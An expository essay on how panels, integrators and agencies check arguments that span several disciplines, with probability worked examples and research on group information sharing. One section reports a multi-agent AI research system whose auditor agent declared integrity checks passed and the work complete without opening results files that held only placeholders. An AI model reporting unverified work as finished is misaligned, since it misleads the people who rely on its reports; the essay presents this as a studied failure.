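Suppose the utility adopts the distributed procedure with three specialists for each of the four fragments. Each specialist is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three specialists are right, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The total is 0.972, compared with 0.9 for a single specialist. The probability that the majorities are right about all four fragments is 0.972⁴, or about 0.89.

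Nobody votes on the three seams, so in effect the panel assumes that they hold. If that assumption is right 85 percent of the time for each seam, the chance that the panel gets the whole argument right falls to 0.89 × 0.61, or 0.55. More specialists help less and less:

| Specialists per fragment | Majority right on one fragment | Right on all four | Right on all four, and the seams hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
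| 1 | 0.900 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |

The last column cannot exceed 0.61, the chance that all three seams hold, however many specialists the utility adds. In practice it would level off below that, because specialists in one field learn from the same textbooks and make some of the same mistakes.

These chances of a correct verdict also apply only before anyone knows what the verdict is. Once a majority has approved a fragment, the chance that it is true depends on how often its author's claims are true. Approval by at least two of the three specialists raises that chance to 0.99 if four in five of the author's claims are true, and to 0.90 if only one in five is.

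The procedure misses the seams because List (2002) assumes that everybody accepts the "connection rule", which specifies how the premises determine the conclusion. This assumption is harmless in the procedure's original setting, because the law supplies the rule in court and the university supplies it in the tenure case. The judges may be wrong about whether there was a contract, but a valid contract and a breach do make the defendant liable.

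In the first solvent report, the connection rule was the calculation that turned the four figures into $286 million. The seams between disciplines were inside that rule, so more votes on the four figures would not have revealed that it used a peak where it should have used an average.

List's air pollution example comes closer to having people vote on the connection, because one of its premises is a link: *if* the average particle level exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre, residents have a significantly increased risk of disease. But an expert in human physiology can judge that link, so it is a fragment. The seam is whether "average particle level" means the same thing in both premises. List uses the letter p for both, so his notation rules out any difference. If the people who measured the air used a yearly average but the physiologists meant a daily one, both premises could be true without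 supporting the conclusion.

The utility can include a seam in the procedure by writing it as a premise, such as "the hydrogeologist's 50 micrograms is the lifetime average at the tap that the toxicologist's formula needs". It then needs people who can judge that premise. Suppose it finds three for each seam, each right 90 percent of the time. With one specialist per fragment, 13 people would get the whole argument right 60 percent of the time, slightly better than 20 specialists who look only at the fragments. With three people for every fragment and every seam, they would get it right 82 percent of the time. Both calculations assume that people can judge a seam as well as a specialist judges her own field, which may be optimistic.

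### Several lines of support

Every part of the argument so far has been necessary, so each additional part could only lower the chance that the whole holds. Separate arguments for the same conclusion instead raise the chance that at least one is sound. Suppose a second team argues for the treatment plant from different data, and its argument also has a 0.50 chance of being sound. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25, so the chance that at least one is sound is 0.75. A third such argument would raise it to 0.88.

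If both arguments rely on the same seam, the gain is smaller. Suppose they convert the concentration into a dose in the same way, and this conversion has an 85 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each argument has a 59 percent chance of being sound, and there is an 83 percent chance that at least one is. Multiplying 83 percent by 0.85 gives an overall chance of 71 percent that at least one argument is sound, instead of 75 percent. Adding more arguments that use the same conversion could never raise that chance above 85 percent.

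Evidence that merely makes a conclusion more likely works in a similar way. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the solvent causes liver cancer, or odds of 1 to 4. She then reads a study that found extra cases among factory workers. She estimates such a study had a 60 percent chance of finding extra cases if the solvent causes cancer, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The finding is six times as likely if the solvent causes cancer, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, or a probability of 60 percent.

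An economist who studied compensation claims also found extra cases of liver cancer. Taken alone, this finding is as strong as the first. An AI system that writes a report citing both studies might multiply the odds by six again, reaching 36 to 4, or 90 percent.

But both studies used the medical records of the same factory, and researchers in each field were unaware of the other field's work. If one researcher found extra cases in the records, the other was bound to find them too. The second finding was then certain given the first, whether or not the solvent causes cancer, so the toxicologist should multiply her odds by one and stay at 60 percent.

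A reader often doesn't know whether two studies share data, and even a slight suspicion that they do should lower her confidence in the conclusion. If the solvent is harmless, two independent studies will both find extra cases by chance only 1 percent of the time, but two studies that share data will both do so 10 percent of the time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the data are shared. Then the probability of both findings is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.384 if the solvent causes cancer, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019 if it doesn't. Together they multiply the odds that it causes cancer by about 20 instead of 36, and the toxicologist should end up at 83 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the data are shared, she should end up at 69 percent, not far above what a single study would give her.

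## Whether specialists who meet find what separate reviews miss

In all these calculations, each specialist judges her own claims separately and somebody else combines the verdicts. The water utility could instead invite them all to a meeting. The toxicologist could ask the hydrogeologist whether 50 micrograms per litre is an average or a peak, and the answer would quickly reveal a fault that both written reviews had missed. Similarly, the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators discussed their discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and the wrong unit came to light two days later. But they already knew when they talked that the spacecraft was lost, whereas a panel reviewing a report usually has no such warning that something is wrong.

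A meeting can also make the verdicts less independent. In the earlier example, the majority of three independent toxicologists was right 97 percent of the time. If two of them agree with whoever speaks first, the majority is right only 90 percent of the time, the same as a single specialist.

Whether meeting is worth this risk depends on how well groups bring out what their members separately know. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with puzzles called *hidden profiles*. In these puzzles, the facts everyone knows favour a poor option, and the group can see that another option is better only by combining facts scattered among its members.

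### Facts that only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked university students to read about three invented candidates for student body president and then choose the best one in groups of four. Each profile contained 16 items, which other people had rated in advance. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral.

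In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, Stasser and Titus divided some of the items among the members. One way of dividing them made B look better than A to everybody:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each member read | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |
| What the four members knew between them | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |

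The instructions warned all the students that other members might have different information. To find the better candidate, they only had to tell each other what they had read.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 15 chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only seven did, and each of those seven included at least two people who had preferred A from the start. Discussion did not correct the bias in the other groups. Among students who had read the version in the table, support for B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Overall, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who had been the favourite or joint favourite before the discussion.

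Stasser and Titus explain this partly by arithmetic. Suppose each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, but a fact they all know has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of eight, the figures would be 30 and 94 percent, so adding people makes the imbalance worse. Stasser and Titus also attribute it to people's tendency to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer. After discussion, members of the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read before the meeting.

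Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found groups with a hidden profile eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. "Eight times less likely" could refer to probability or to odds. If fully informed groups succeed 83 percent of the time, as in the 1985 experiment, groups with a hidden profile would succeed about 10 percent of the time on the first reading and about 38 percent on the second. Either would be a poor result for groups that had all the facts they needed. The same paper adds that larger groups typically talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on what everyone knows, without necessarily making better decisions.

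*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* tested whether the students chose poorly because they did not care or because they wanted different things from a candidate. It gave group members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

### Mentioning a fact and using it

Researchers disagree about whether groups fail because the facts never come up or because people ignore them when they do. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that just one member knew. This suggests that a panel mainly needs to bring up the facts that just one member knows.

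In one experiment in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had each participant read her own share of the information about some job applicants. Instead of joining a discussion, she then read the record of one in which people exchanged everything they knew. Nobody could withhold a fact or press her to agree, but participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profiles. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt propose that people judge new information by whether it fits the preference they have already formed.

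*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points to repetition. Group members mention and repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones, and listeners fail to correct for this, so they count the same argument more than once. If four people on the solvent panel each say that the benefit is more than three times the cost, the panel may feel it has four reasons to build the plant, even though all four people are quoting the same page.

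Both explanations can be partly right, and they call for different remedies. Circulating every specialist's form before the meeting would make up for facts that nobody mentions there. It would help less with a reader who already favours the plant and skims each form for reasons to approve it.

### What makes groups share more

Disagreement before the meeting seems to help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups decided better when their members disagreed beforehand than when all members started with the same wrong preference. Stasser and Titus had expected this but found no sign of it. When they divided the information so that members would split between B and C, two groups out of 17 chose A, compared with five out of 21 when most members leaned towards B. With so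 few groups, their experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

If nobody disagrees, the utility can ask somebody to argue against the plant. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. The paper recommends the technique only for teams used to criticizing each other constructively.

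It also matters whether the specialists know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but when each member had clues the others lacked, groups did better if at least two members knew each other. This was apparently because strangers tended to add up their opinions while acquaintances pooled their information. A toxicologist, a hydrogeologist, a demographer and an economist whom the utility has hired for one report are probably strangers, so they may be inclined to vote before they have shared what they know.

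*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer facts if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer, like a murder mystery, than if they think they are making a judgment. The wording of the utility's question could therefore matter. "Does the benefit exceed $90 million once every figure means what the calculation needs?" sounds more like a problem with an answer than "Do you support the plant?"

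Preparation takes less effort than any of these. According to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. It would make sense for each specialist to write down her conditions and doubts in advance. Asking her to write down a verdict on the plant is riskier. It would protect her opinion from the influence of the most forceful speaker, but if Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt are right, it might also lead her to discount what the others say.

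### The solvent report as a hidden profile

The first solvent report fits this pattern closely. Suppose the hydrogeologist knows that her figure is a peak, and the toxicologist knows that hers is an upper estimate. Each corrects only her own figure and finds that the plant is still worth its cost. The demographer and the economist know of no fault. All four would then come to the meeting in favour of the plant, even though it is not worth its cost once both corrections are made.

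Both specialists have also read the same report, which argues fluently for building. In the experiments, the shared facts mislead because a psychologist chose them to, but a persuasive report with a wrong conclusion misleads its reviewers in the same way. If each specialist has a 30 percent chance of mentioning her reservation, and neither remark prompts the other, both reservations come up only 9 percent of the time. But one remark might well prompt the other, which is the best reason to hold a meeting.

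Specialists are in some ways better placed than the students, because they know that their colleagues know different things and can often guess what to ask. Real reports are also often right, and then the shared facts support the right conclusion and a panel that discusses only those facts does no harm. The experiments therefore show what tends to happen when the shared facts are misleading, which is the situation a check is supposed to catch, but they don't show how often panels go wrong.

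Specialists are worse placed than students in other ways. Any student can understand that a candidate favours longer visiting hours and decide whether that counts for or against him. If the toxicologist says that her figure is an upper bound, the economist has to recognize that his calculation needs a different kind of figure. He may not realize this, and the minutes would still record that the panel discussed the figure.

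The greatest difference is that the members of a group given a hidden profile always have the facts they need between them, whereas a seam may depend on a fact that no member has. None of the four specialists knows whether the plant will remove the solvent. When the BICEP2 team announced its result, nobody had published good measurements of how strongly the dust in its patch of sky was polarized, so astronomers could not have settled the matter by pooling published data. At best, the members of such a group will realize that none of them knows the answer. That is still useful if somebody then adds the claim to the list of those that no expert covers, but no experiment with hidden profiles tests whether groups come to this realization.

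### Deferring to the specialist

A panel of specialists can also easily avoid arguments by letting each member settle the questions in her own field. There are good reasons for this deference, since specialists are usually much more reliable in their own fields than in others. Without it, three outsiders who shared a mistake could outvote the toxicologist on toxicology.

Specialists who meet can still miss a question that each thinks is the other's to answer, such as whether 50 micrograms is the figure the toxicologist's formula needs. The hydrogeologist may leave this to the toxicologist because it concerns her formula, while the toxicologist leaves it to the hydrogeologist, whose measurement it is. The same thing happened with the two specialists whose forms cited each other about the water filter, but a written form at least shows whom each of them relied on. In a meeting, both say nothing,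 and the others take their silence for agreement.

Deference can also keep useful facts out of the discussion. If the demographer knows that many households in the area drink bottled water, which affects the dose, she may not mention it because she thinks the dose is the toxicologist's business. Questioning a colleague's field also invites questions about one's own, so panel members can end up avoiding such questions and failing to check how their parts of the argument fit together.

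It seems best for specialists to defer to one another on claims within a fragment, but not at the seams, where one specialist uses a number that another supplies. For each seam on the claim map, the chair can ask the specialist who supplies the number what it means, and the specialist who uses it what she needs it to mean, before either has heard the other's answer. This takes a few minutes, and the toxicologist still judges the toxicological claims.

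The chair can also ask each member to read out a list of what they did not examine. The groundwater survey will be on the toxicologist's list but not on the hydrogeologist's. If inhaled solvent is on every list, nobody has checked it. An editor who sends a paper to three reviewers from different fields could ask each for the same list and compare them. The editor would not need to understand the paper to spot a section that none of the three had examined.

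### An audit that nobody checked

AI agents that divide up a task can leave the same kind of gap, even though they don't have to worry about offending colleagues. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that carries out research projects with separate agents. A "scientist" plans experiments and interprets the results, a "coder" runs them, an "auditor" looks for faults and a "writer" drafts the paper. In one project, the system was developing a program that picks the best of several robot-control models for a task. The human researchers had required each of six key measures to pass a statistical test before any writing began.

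After many rounds of experiments, the auditor reported that the system had found the best design, that the data had passed every integrity check and that no more experiments were needed. But more than thirty files that should have held the winning design's results contained only placeholder values. The auditor had confirmed that the folders existed and held the right number of files, but had not opened any of the results. None of the six tests had been met. The researchers discovered this the next morning, after the system had drafted a paper.

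Sun and colleagues then gave a snapshot of the same files to a single language model about as capable as any one of the agents. They told it only that it was taking over the project and should decide what to do next. It read the audit report, opened the results files and immediately found that the project had not met its requirements.

Their explanation is that every agent relied on another, whereas a single agent responsible for the whole project had nobody else to rely on. The scientist assumed that the auditor had checked the results, the auditor assumed that a reviewer would handle the statistical tests, and the writer assumed that the scientist had verified everything. The scientist also stopped work because the auditor reported that the work was finished, so its decision added nothing to the audit.

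This is a single case reported by the system's developers, who also state that the system itself generated the appendix describing it. According to one passage in that appendix, every audit in the project found problems that needed a response before work could continue, which is hard to reconcile with an audit after which the project moved on to the writing stage. The roles were functions within one project, not disciplines, and checking the files took no expertise. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the labour, because the single model had not been through the earlier rounds, and an auditor new to the project might have opened the files too.

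Two other failures in the appendix are closer to errors at the boundary between parts of the work. In the robotics project, the system compared a baseline model with several others although it had tested them under different conditions. No agent noticed the mismatch until the researchers traced where the data had come from. In a biology project, Agon ranked two models from different download sites as separate competitors, although they produced identical output. The researchers caught the double counting by writing a script that compared every pair.

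Sun and colleagues do not conclude that one agent should do everything. Using a single agent would remove the gaps between roles, but also the parallel work and the chance for a second agent to question what the first has settled on. In their projects a human scientist covered the gaps, and they leave open whether a simpler remedy would be enough. A rule that rejects placeholder values would have caught the empty files, though people usually write such rules only after a failure like this one.

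### Hidden profiles for language models

The Agon agents mostly passed files to one another, but researchers have also given hidden profiles to groups of language models that hold a discussion. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, that a tunnel leads to East Town and that a bridge leads to West City, where the hotels are ready. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach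 it by road.

This task resembles checking an argument where two disciplines meet more closely than choosing a student president does, because its facts have to be combined. The height of the river is a reason to avoid the bridge only when somebody connects it with the dam, just as the hydrogeologist's peak rules out the plant only when somebody combines it with the toxicologist's upper estimate.

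Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent in groups and 98 percent alone with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people, with the same pattern:

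| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both the people and GPT-4.1, so these groups did better than members who never met. The people gained a little over half of what they could have gained from having all the facts, and GPT-4.1 gained less than a third. Longer discussion did not close the gap for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20. Larger groups also tended to gain less. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and each size above four had only five tasks.

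All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share information much better. The experiments on remedies are probably more useful, because they show where the discussions failed. Li and colleagues ran 18 of the tasks in four ways:

| How the group worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarized each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
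| Two-stage procedure | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Everyone disclosed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When every agent had to disclose what it knew, the problem almost disappeared, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. This result agrees better with Winquist and Larson than with Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, and may reflect a real difference between these models and people. The summaries helped less, because an agent can only summarize what somebody has said.

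When the researchers told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23 to 49 percent. The same change lowered accuracy from 89 to 31 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because its agents were already sharing information well and the dissenter got in the way. A devil's advocate is therefore not a safe default for a group of AI agents, and research on human groups gives further reasons for caution.

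Later work tries to manage the discussion more actively. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same 65 tasks and tells each agent to consider what information the others may have or lack, and to keep its observations separate from its interpretations. *Consilience* (2026) argues that adding agents or rounds doesn't guarantee better reasoning, and that the system has to decide when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop.

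A human panel cannot copy the most successful remedy, because an agent in these tasks can recite its short list of facts, but a toxicologist with twenty years of experience can't disclose everything she knows. The two-stage procedure is easier to borrow. In the first stage, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two facts that bear on the decision and giving one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the second, each agent states the strongest evidence and whatever remains uncertain, and then votes. The agents aren't told that their information differs, and nobody has to know in advance which facts are missing.

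If each specialist were asked for one reason why the plant might be a mistake, the toxicologist would quite likely mention that her 0.1 is an upper estimate, and the hydrogeologist that her 50 is a peak. The specialists should not vote on the conclusion. But someone in the room has to put both corrections into the same calculation, or the panel will approve the plant despite having heard every fact it needed.

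## Making one person or team answerable for the whole argument

The surest way to get both corrections into the same calculation is to make someone responsible for it. An *integrator* is a person or team answerable for the whole argument, including the connections between its parts. The specialists still judge their own parts, while the integrator checks whether what each one supplies is what the next one needs. If a connection goes unchecked, the integrator has to explain why.

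Three public bodies have long had to combine the work of several disciplines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs to know how hard an earthquake might shake a nuclear plant. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Their arrangements differ:

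| | FDA | NRC | IARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the fragments | Reviewers from each discipline | Two teams of evaluators | Subgroups of experts |
| Who owns the seams | The review team, in a joint document | A project technical integrator | The whole group, using a published rule |
| How it records disagreement | In the joint document, plus separate reviews by dissenters | As weights on competing models, with reasons | Sometimes as a summary of alternative interpretations |
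| Evidence that it works | The agency's own assessment | Experience from past studies | Experience from past evaluations |

### The FDA's joint reviews

A team that reviews a new drug for the FDA includes doctors, pharmacologists, toxicologists and statisticians. Under the old arrangement, the specialists in each discipline wrote their own review and handed it to a cross-discipline team leader. Farchione, an FDA manager, told a conference that this handover was "the first time that you get this broad overview", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. She said the process could be "siloed" and hoped that earlier discussion would prevent some of the "last-minute panic".

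The FDA therefore had an integrator, but she saw the argument last. If the water utility's integrator learns in the final week that 50 micrograms is a peak, she has to either ask the toxicologist and the economist to redo finished work or leave the error in.

The FDA also tried a "Unireview", in which each discipline wrote its own section of one shared document. When the FDA analysed its process, it found that both formats repeated a lot of material and did little to help disciplines work together. The reasoning on issues that crossed disciplines also needed to be clearer. The solvent report has the same weakness as a Unireview, since it puts chapters from four fields in one document without requiring anyone to connect them.

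The FDA has replaced both formats with an Integrated Review, which the team writes together. Reviewers collaborate earlier and more often, and they concentrate on the main issues. In a solvent report written this way, the hydrogeologist and the toxicologist might have to write a joint chapter on how much solvent people will swallow over a lifetime. They would then be unlikely to mistake a peak for an average.

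According to FDA slides, when reviewers disagree, the executive summary describes the main disagreements and how the team resolved them. Reviewers who still object to a significant part of the assessment, or to the final decision, can add separate reviews.

Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc* reports that some outsiders worried about "groupthink" and wanted the FDA to keep publishing comments from individual disciplines. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Document Would Dramatically Downsize Public Information* adds that the new integrated review gives less insight into the agency's thinking than the memoranda, subject reviews and meeting minutes the FDA used to disclose.

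The worry about groupthink is partly justified. A separate review preserves a disagreement that lasts to the end, but not a doubt that a toxicologist raised in March and dropped in April because her colleagues seemed sure. The utility can guard against losing such doubts by having each specialist fill in her form before the first meeting and attaching the unchanged forms to the joint report.

It is hard to say how much better the new reviews are. The FDA has extended them to all new molecular entities and original biological product applications, and it says that this and related reforms have had a positive impact. But the agency is judging its own reform. Its stated reasons for the change concern duplication and clarity, and include no count of errors that separate reviews missed and joint ones caught.

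### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

Engineers combine two models to estimate how strongly the ground might shake at a nuclear plant. The source model describes where earthquakes can start, how large they can be and how often they happen. The ground-motion model predicts how much the site will shake in an earthquake of a given size at a given distance. Both models require a lot of expert judgment because data are scarce.

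In the 1980s, two major studies of seismic hazard in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other organizations then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for using experts in 1997. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* revised the procedure in 2018.

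The procedure separates several roles. *Resource experts* present data and its limits without taking sides. *Proponent experts* argue for a particular model and defend it against challenges. *Evaluators* question both groups and judge all the available models, including any they developed themselves. The evaluators then act as *technical integrators*, who combine the defensible models into a source model or a ground-motion model, weight each alternative, and explain the weights and any omissions. They must leave out any model they consider indefensible, rather than give it a small weight to avoid conflict with a colleague.

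One person can play two of these roles at different times, but everyone in the room has to know when she switches. Making the switch clear would also help the utility. A hydrogeologist who has spent months on a survey will naturally want to defend it, and it is better that she does so openly than while she is supposed to be judging it impartially.

A *project technical integrator* looks after the seam between the two models and is expected to talk to both teams early and often. These are some of the things the teams have to agree on:

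| Point to settle | Why the two models can fail to fit |
| --- | --- |
| Scale of magnitude | Nearly all modern ground-motion equations use one scale, so the source model has to use it too. |
| Distance | Most modern equations measure distance from the whole rupture, so the source team has to specify the depth and angle of faults. |
| Smallest earthquake | The calculation may include earthquakes smaller than those the equations were designed for. |
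| Rock and soil | Engineers often calculate the shaking of rock first and add the effect of soil later, which can count the same variability twice. |

The integrator doesn't always need to know which option is best. For instance, instruments record horizontal shaking in two directions, and there are several ways to turn the two records into one number. The NRC says that none of these definitions is always correct. The one chosen has to fit the way engineers will use the result.

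The job still requires extensive experience with such studies and a good understanding of every part of the model, but it may not take much time. In several successful projects, the leader of one of the two teams also did this job. The NRC says this arrangement works well for the interface between the models but can leave that leader with a very heavy workload.

A separate panel reviews the study from the beginning, while there is still time to change course. Its members decide whether the teams considered the full range of data and views and justified their choices, but they don't have to agree with the models. The review is complete only when the panel puts its conclusions in a closure letter.

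The guidelines are also meant to stop experts from steering towards a particular answer. Analysts often calculate early results to find out which questions matter most. The NRC suggests presenting these results relative to a base case, so that the experts see how much each choice matters but not how strong the shaking would be.

This would have helped with the solvent report, where each specialist let her own fault pass. Suppose the integrator had told the hydrogeologist only that using the average would cut the benefit by 60 percent, without mentioning the $286 million or the $90 million. The hydrogeologist would then have had no reason to think the fault was harmless.

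The evidence for the procedure comes mainly from people who use it. The guidelines draw on interviews with practitioners and 20 years of experience, and USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) reports experience from actual studies. The NRC claims that the main benefit is "regulatory assurance", meaning confidence that a study has properly considered the available data, models and methods. All US nuclear power plants now have a study at the third of the procedure's four levels, so regulators and owners evidently find it useful. It is harder to know whether the procedure makes estimates more accurate, because the estimates often concern shaking that a site would experience only once in 10,000 years.

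### IARC's published rule

IARC (2019) combines its experts' findings with the help of a rule that it publishes in advance. For each volume of its *Monographs*, four subgroups review exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms, which are the ways a substance might cause cancer. They meet for about eight days. The subgroups first agree on their own drafts, and the last three rate the strength of their evidence. The whole group then revises and adopts the drafts and ratings, and the chair proposes an overall classification. This is part of the rule:

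| Evidence in humans | Evidence in animals | Evidence on mechanisms | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Not classifiable |

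The last two rows deal with how evidence on mechanisms affects the use of animal evidence. A substance may give rats tumours through a process that does not occur in people, in which case the rat studies provide little evidence about human cancer even if they are flawless. The rule requires the group to take this into account. It also requires the evidence on mechanisms to concern the same tumour sites as the animal evidence, so the group can't dismiss a liver tumour because of a finding about kidneys.

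Studies of cancer in humans also depend on expertise in exposure. A study of factory workers, for example, depends on how well the researchers measured what the workers were exposed to. According to IARC's *2019 Preamble summary statement* (2019), an advisory group recommended evaluating these measurements more critically. Under the current procedure, the experts on exposure assess them together with the experts on human studies.

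A published rule makes the last step easy to check, because anyone can look up which classification normally follows from a set of ratings. It also makes it harder for a group to change how the ratings combine after seeing the result. But IARC has refined its rule over decades, for a question that comes up repeatedly. The utility will decide only once whether to build this plant, and nobody has published a rule for that decision.

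IARC also limits itself to rating the evidence that a substance *can* cause cancer, and does not estimate how many cases a given dose will cause. A report that took "carcinogenic" to mean "dangerous at 20 micrograms per litre" would make an error in carrying the classification from one discipline to another, even if the classification was right.

The group aims for consensus, which doesn't have to be unanimous. When members disagree, the chair may poll them, and the group may publish a summary of the alternative interpretations, the reasons for each and how much support each had. IARC does not release working drafts, because it thinks they would give an incomplete and possibly misleading impression of the consensus. Readers therefore can't see which doubts members gave up before the final version.

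### Whether anyone can answer for the whole

An IARC volume is the joint product of the group, and no part of it has an individual author, so it may be hard to say who should explain a mistake. In 1997, Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed remedying this problem in scientific papers with a *guarantor*, who takes responsibility for the work as a whole. But Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argued in 2014 that in some large collaborations nobody can be accountable for the whole.

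Hardwig's 99 physicists make this easy to believe, since even the few who wrote their paper may not have understood the whole experiment.

When no single expert can follow a whole paper, no guarantor can defend every number in it herself. An integrator can still be answerable in a weaker sense, for making sure that somebody can defend each number and that somebody has examined each connection, as long as the team has kept good records. She can say who judged the toxicology, for example, on what conditions, and whether those conditions hold, but she can't promise that the toxicology is right.

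If an AI system wrote the report, it may have logged every step, but perhaps no person chose the figure of 2 litres of water a day. The integrator then has to find somebody willing to defend the figure or list it as a condition of the conclusion.

### Two tests of a generalist reader

The FDA, the NRC and IARC can draw on many experts. A utility may have only an intelligent reader who knows a little about several fields. A debate about the origin of COVID-19 shows how much two such readers can do.

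The entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, which publishes estimates of the probability of disputed claims, and he offered to bet $100,000 on them. Peter Miller accepted. Wilf's side argued that the virus that causes COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, and Miller argued that it had spread naturally from animals. The two sides chose as judges a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

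The debate had three rounds and lasted more than 17 hours. The debaters shared their slides ten days before each round and answered written questions from the judges and each other two days before it. Both judges then gave written decisions in favour of a natural origin.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that when the judges could not tell which side was right, they settled on "some average of the two". He says this favoured Miller, who had given more extreme numbers. Suppose one side says that a piece of evidence had a 1 in 10 chance of arising and the other says 1 in 1,000. A judge who can't decide might choose 1 in 100, halfway between them in orders of magnitude. If the second side had exaggerated a hundredfold and said 1 in 100,000, the halfway point would have dropped tenfold, to 1 in 1,000.

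Wilf lost the debate, so he has a reason to find fault with it. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a blog post, says that Miller did not mean his most extreme odds seriously and that many people held them against him. The odds may have hurt him more than they helped. Still, averaging is a bad habit for an integrator. If she can't tell which of two figures is right, she should say so and look for someone who can.

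Nobody can check whether the judges got the answer right. *Evidence and Echoes*, a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health teaching case on the controversy, says the origin was still unknown when the case was written. The judges' agreement is only weak evidence that they were right, because both had heard the same two sides.

The debate does show that generalists can work through a long argument across several fields at a modest price. The two judges cost $10,000, compared with the $90 million the utility might spend on its plant. But they had help from two opponents who had good reason to look for each other's mistakes. The reader of an AI-written report usually gets only the author's side unless somebody hires a critic.

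In the second case, the reader had to find the faults himself. Young (2026), in *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee*, describes how a physicist questioned an AI system about a detector for a proposed particle collider near Geneva. Such a detector has many parts, and a choice that suits one may cause trouble for another. The AI system first proposed a complete design on its own, and the physicist then went through it part by part:

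| What the AI system proposed | What the physicist pointed out | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A device filled with a very cold liquid, to measure particle energies precisely | Particles must first pass through the wall of the vessel that keeps it cold | The wall cancels the gain in precision, so crystals replaced the liquid |
| A monitor that counts collisions and uses the same events to check what share of them it catches | The reasoning is circular | The monitor needed another way to check itself |
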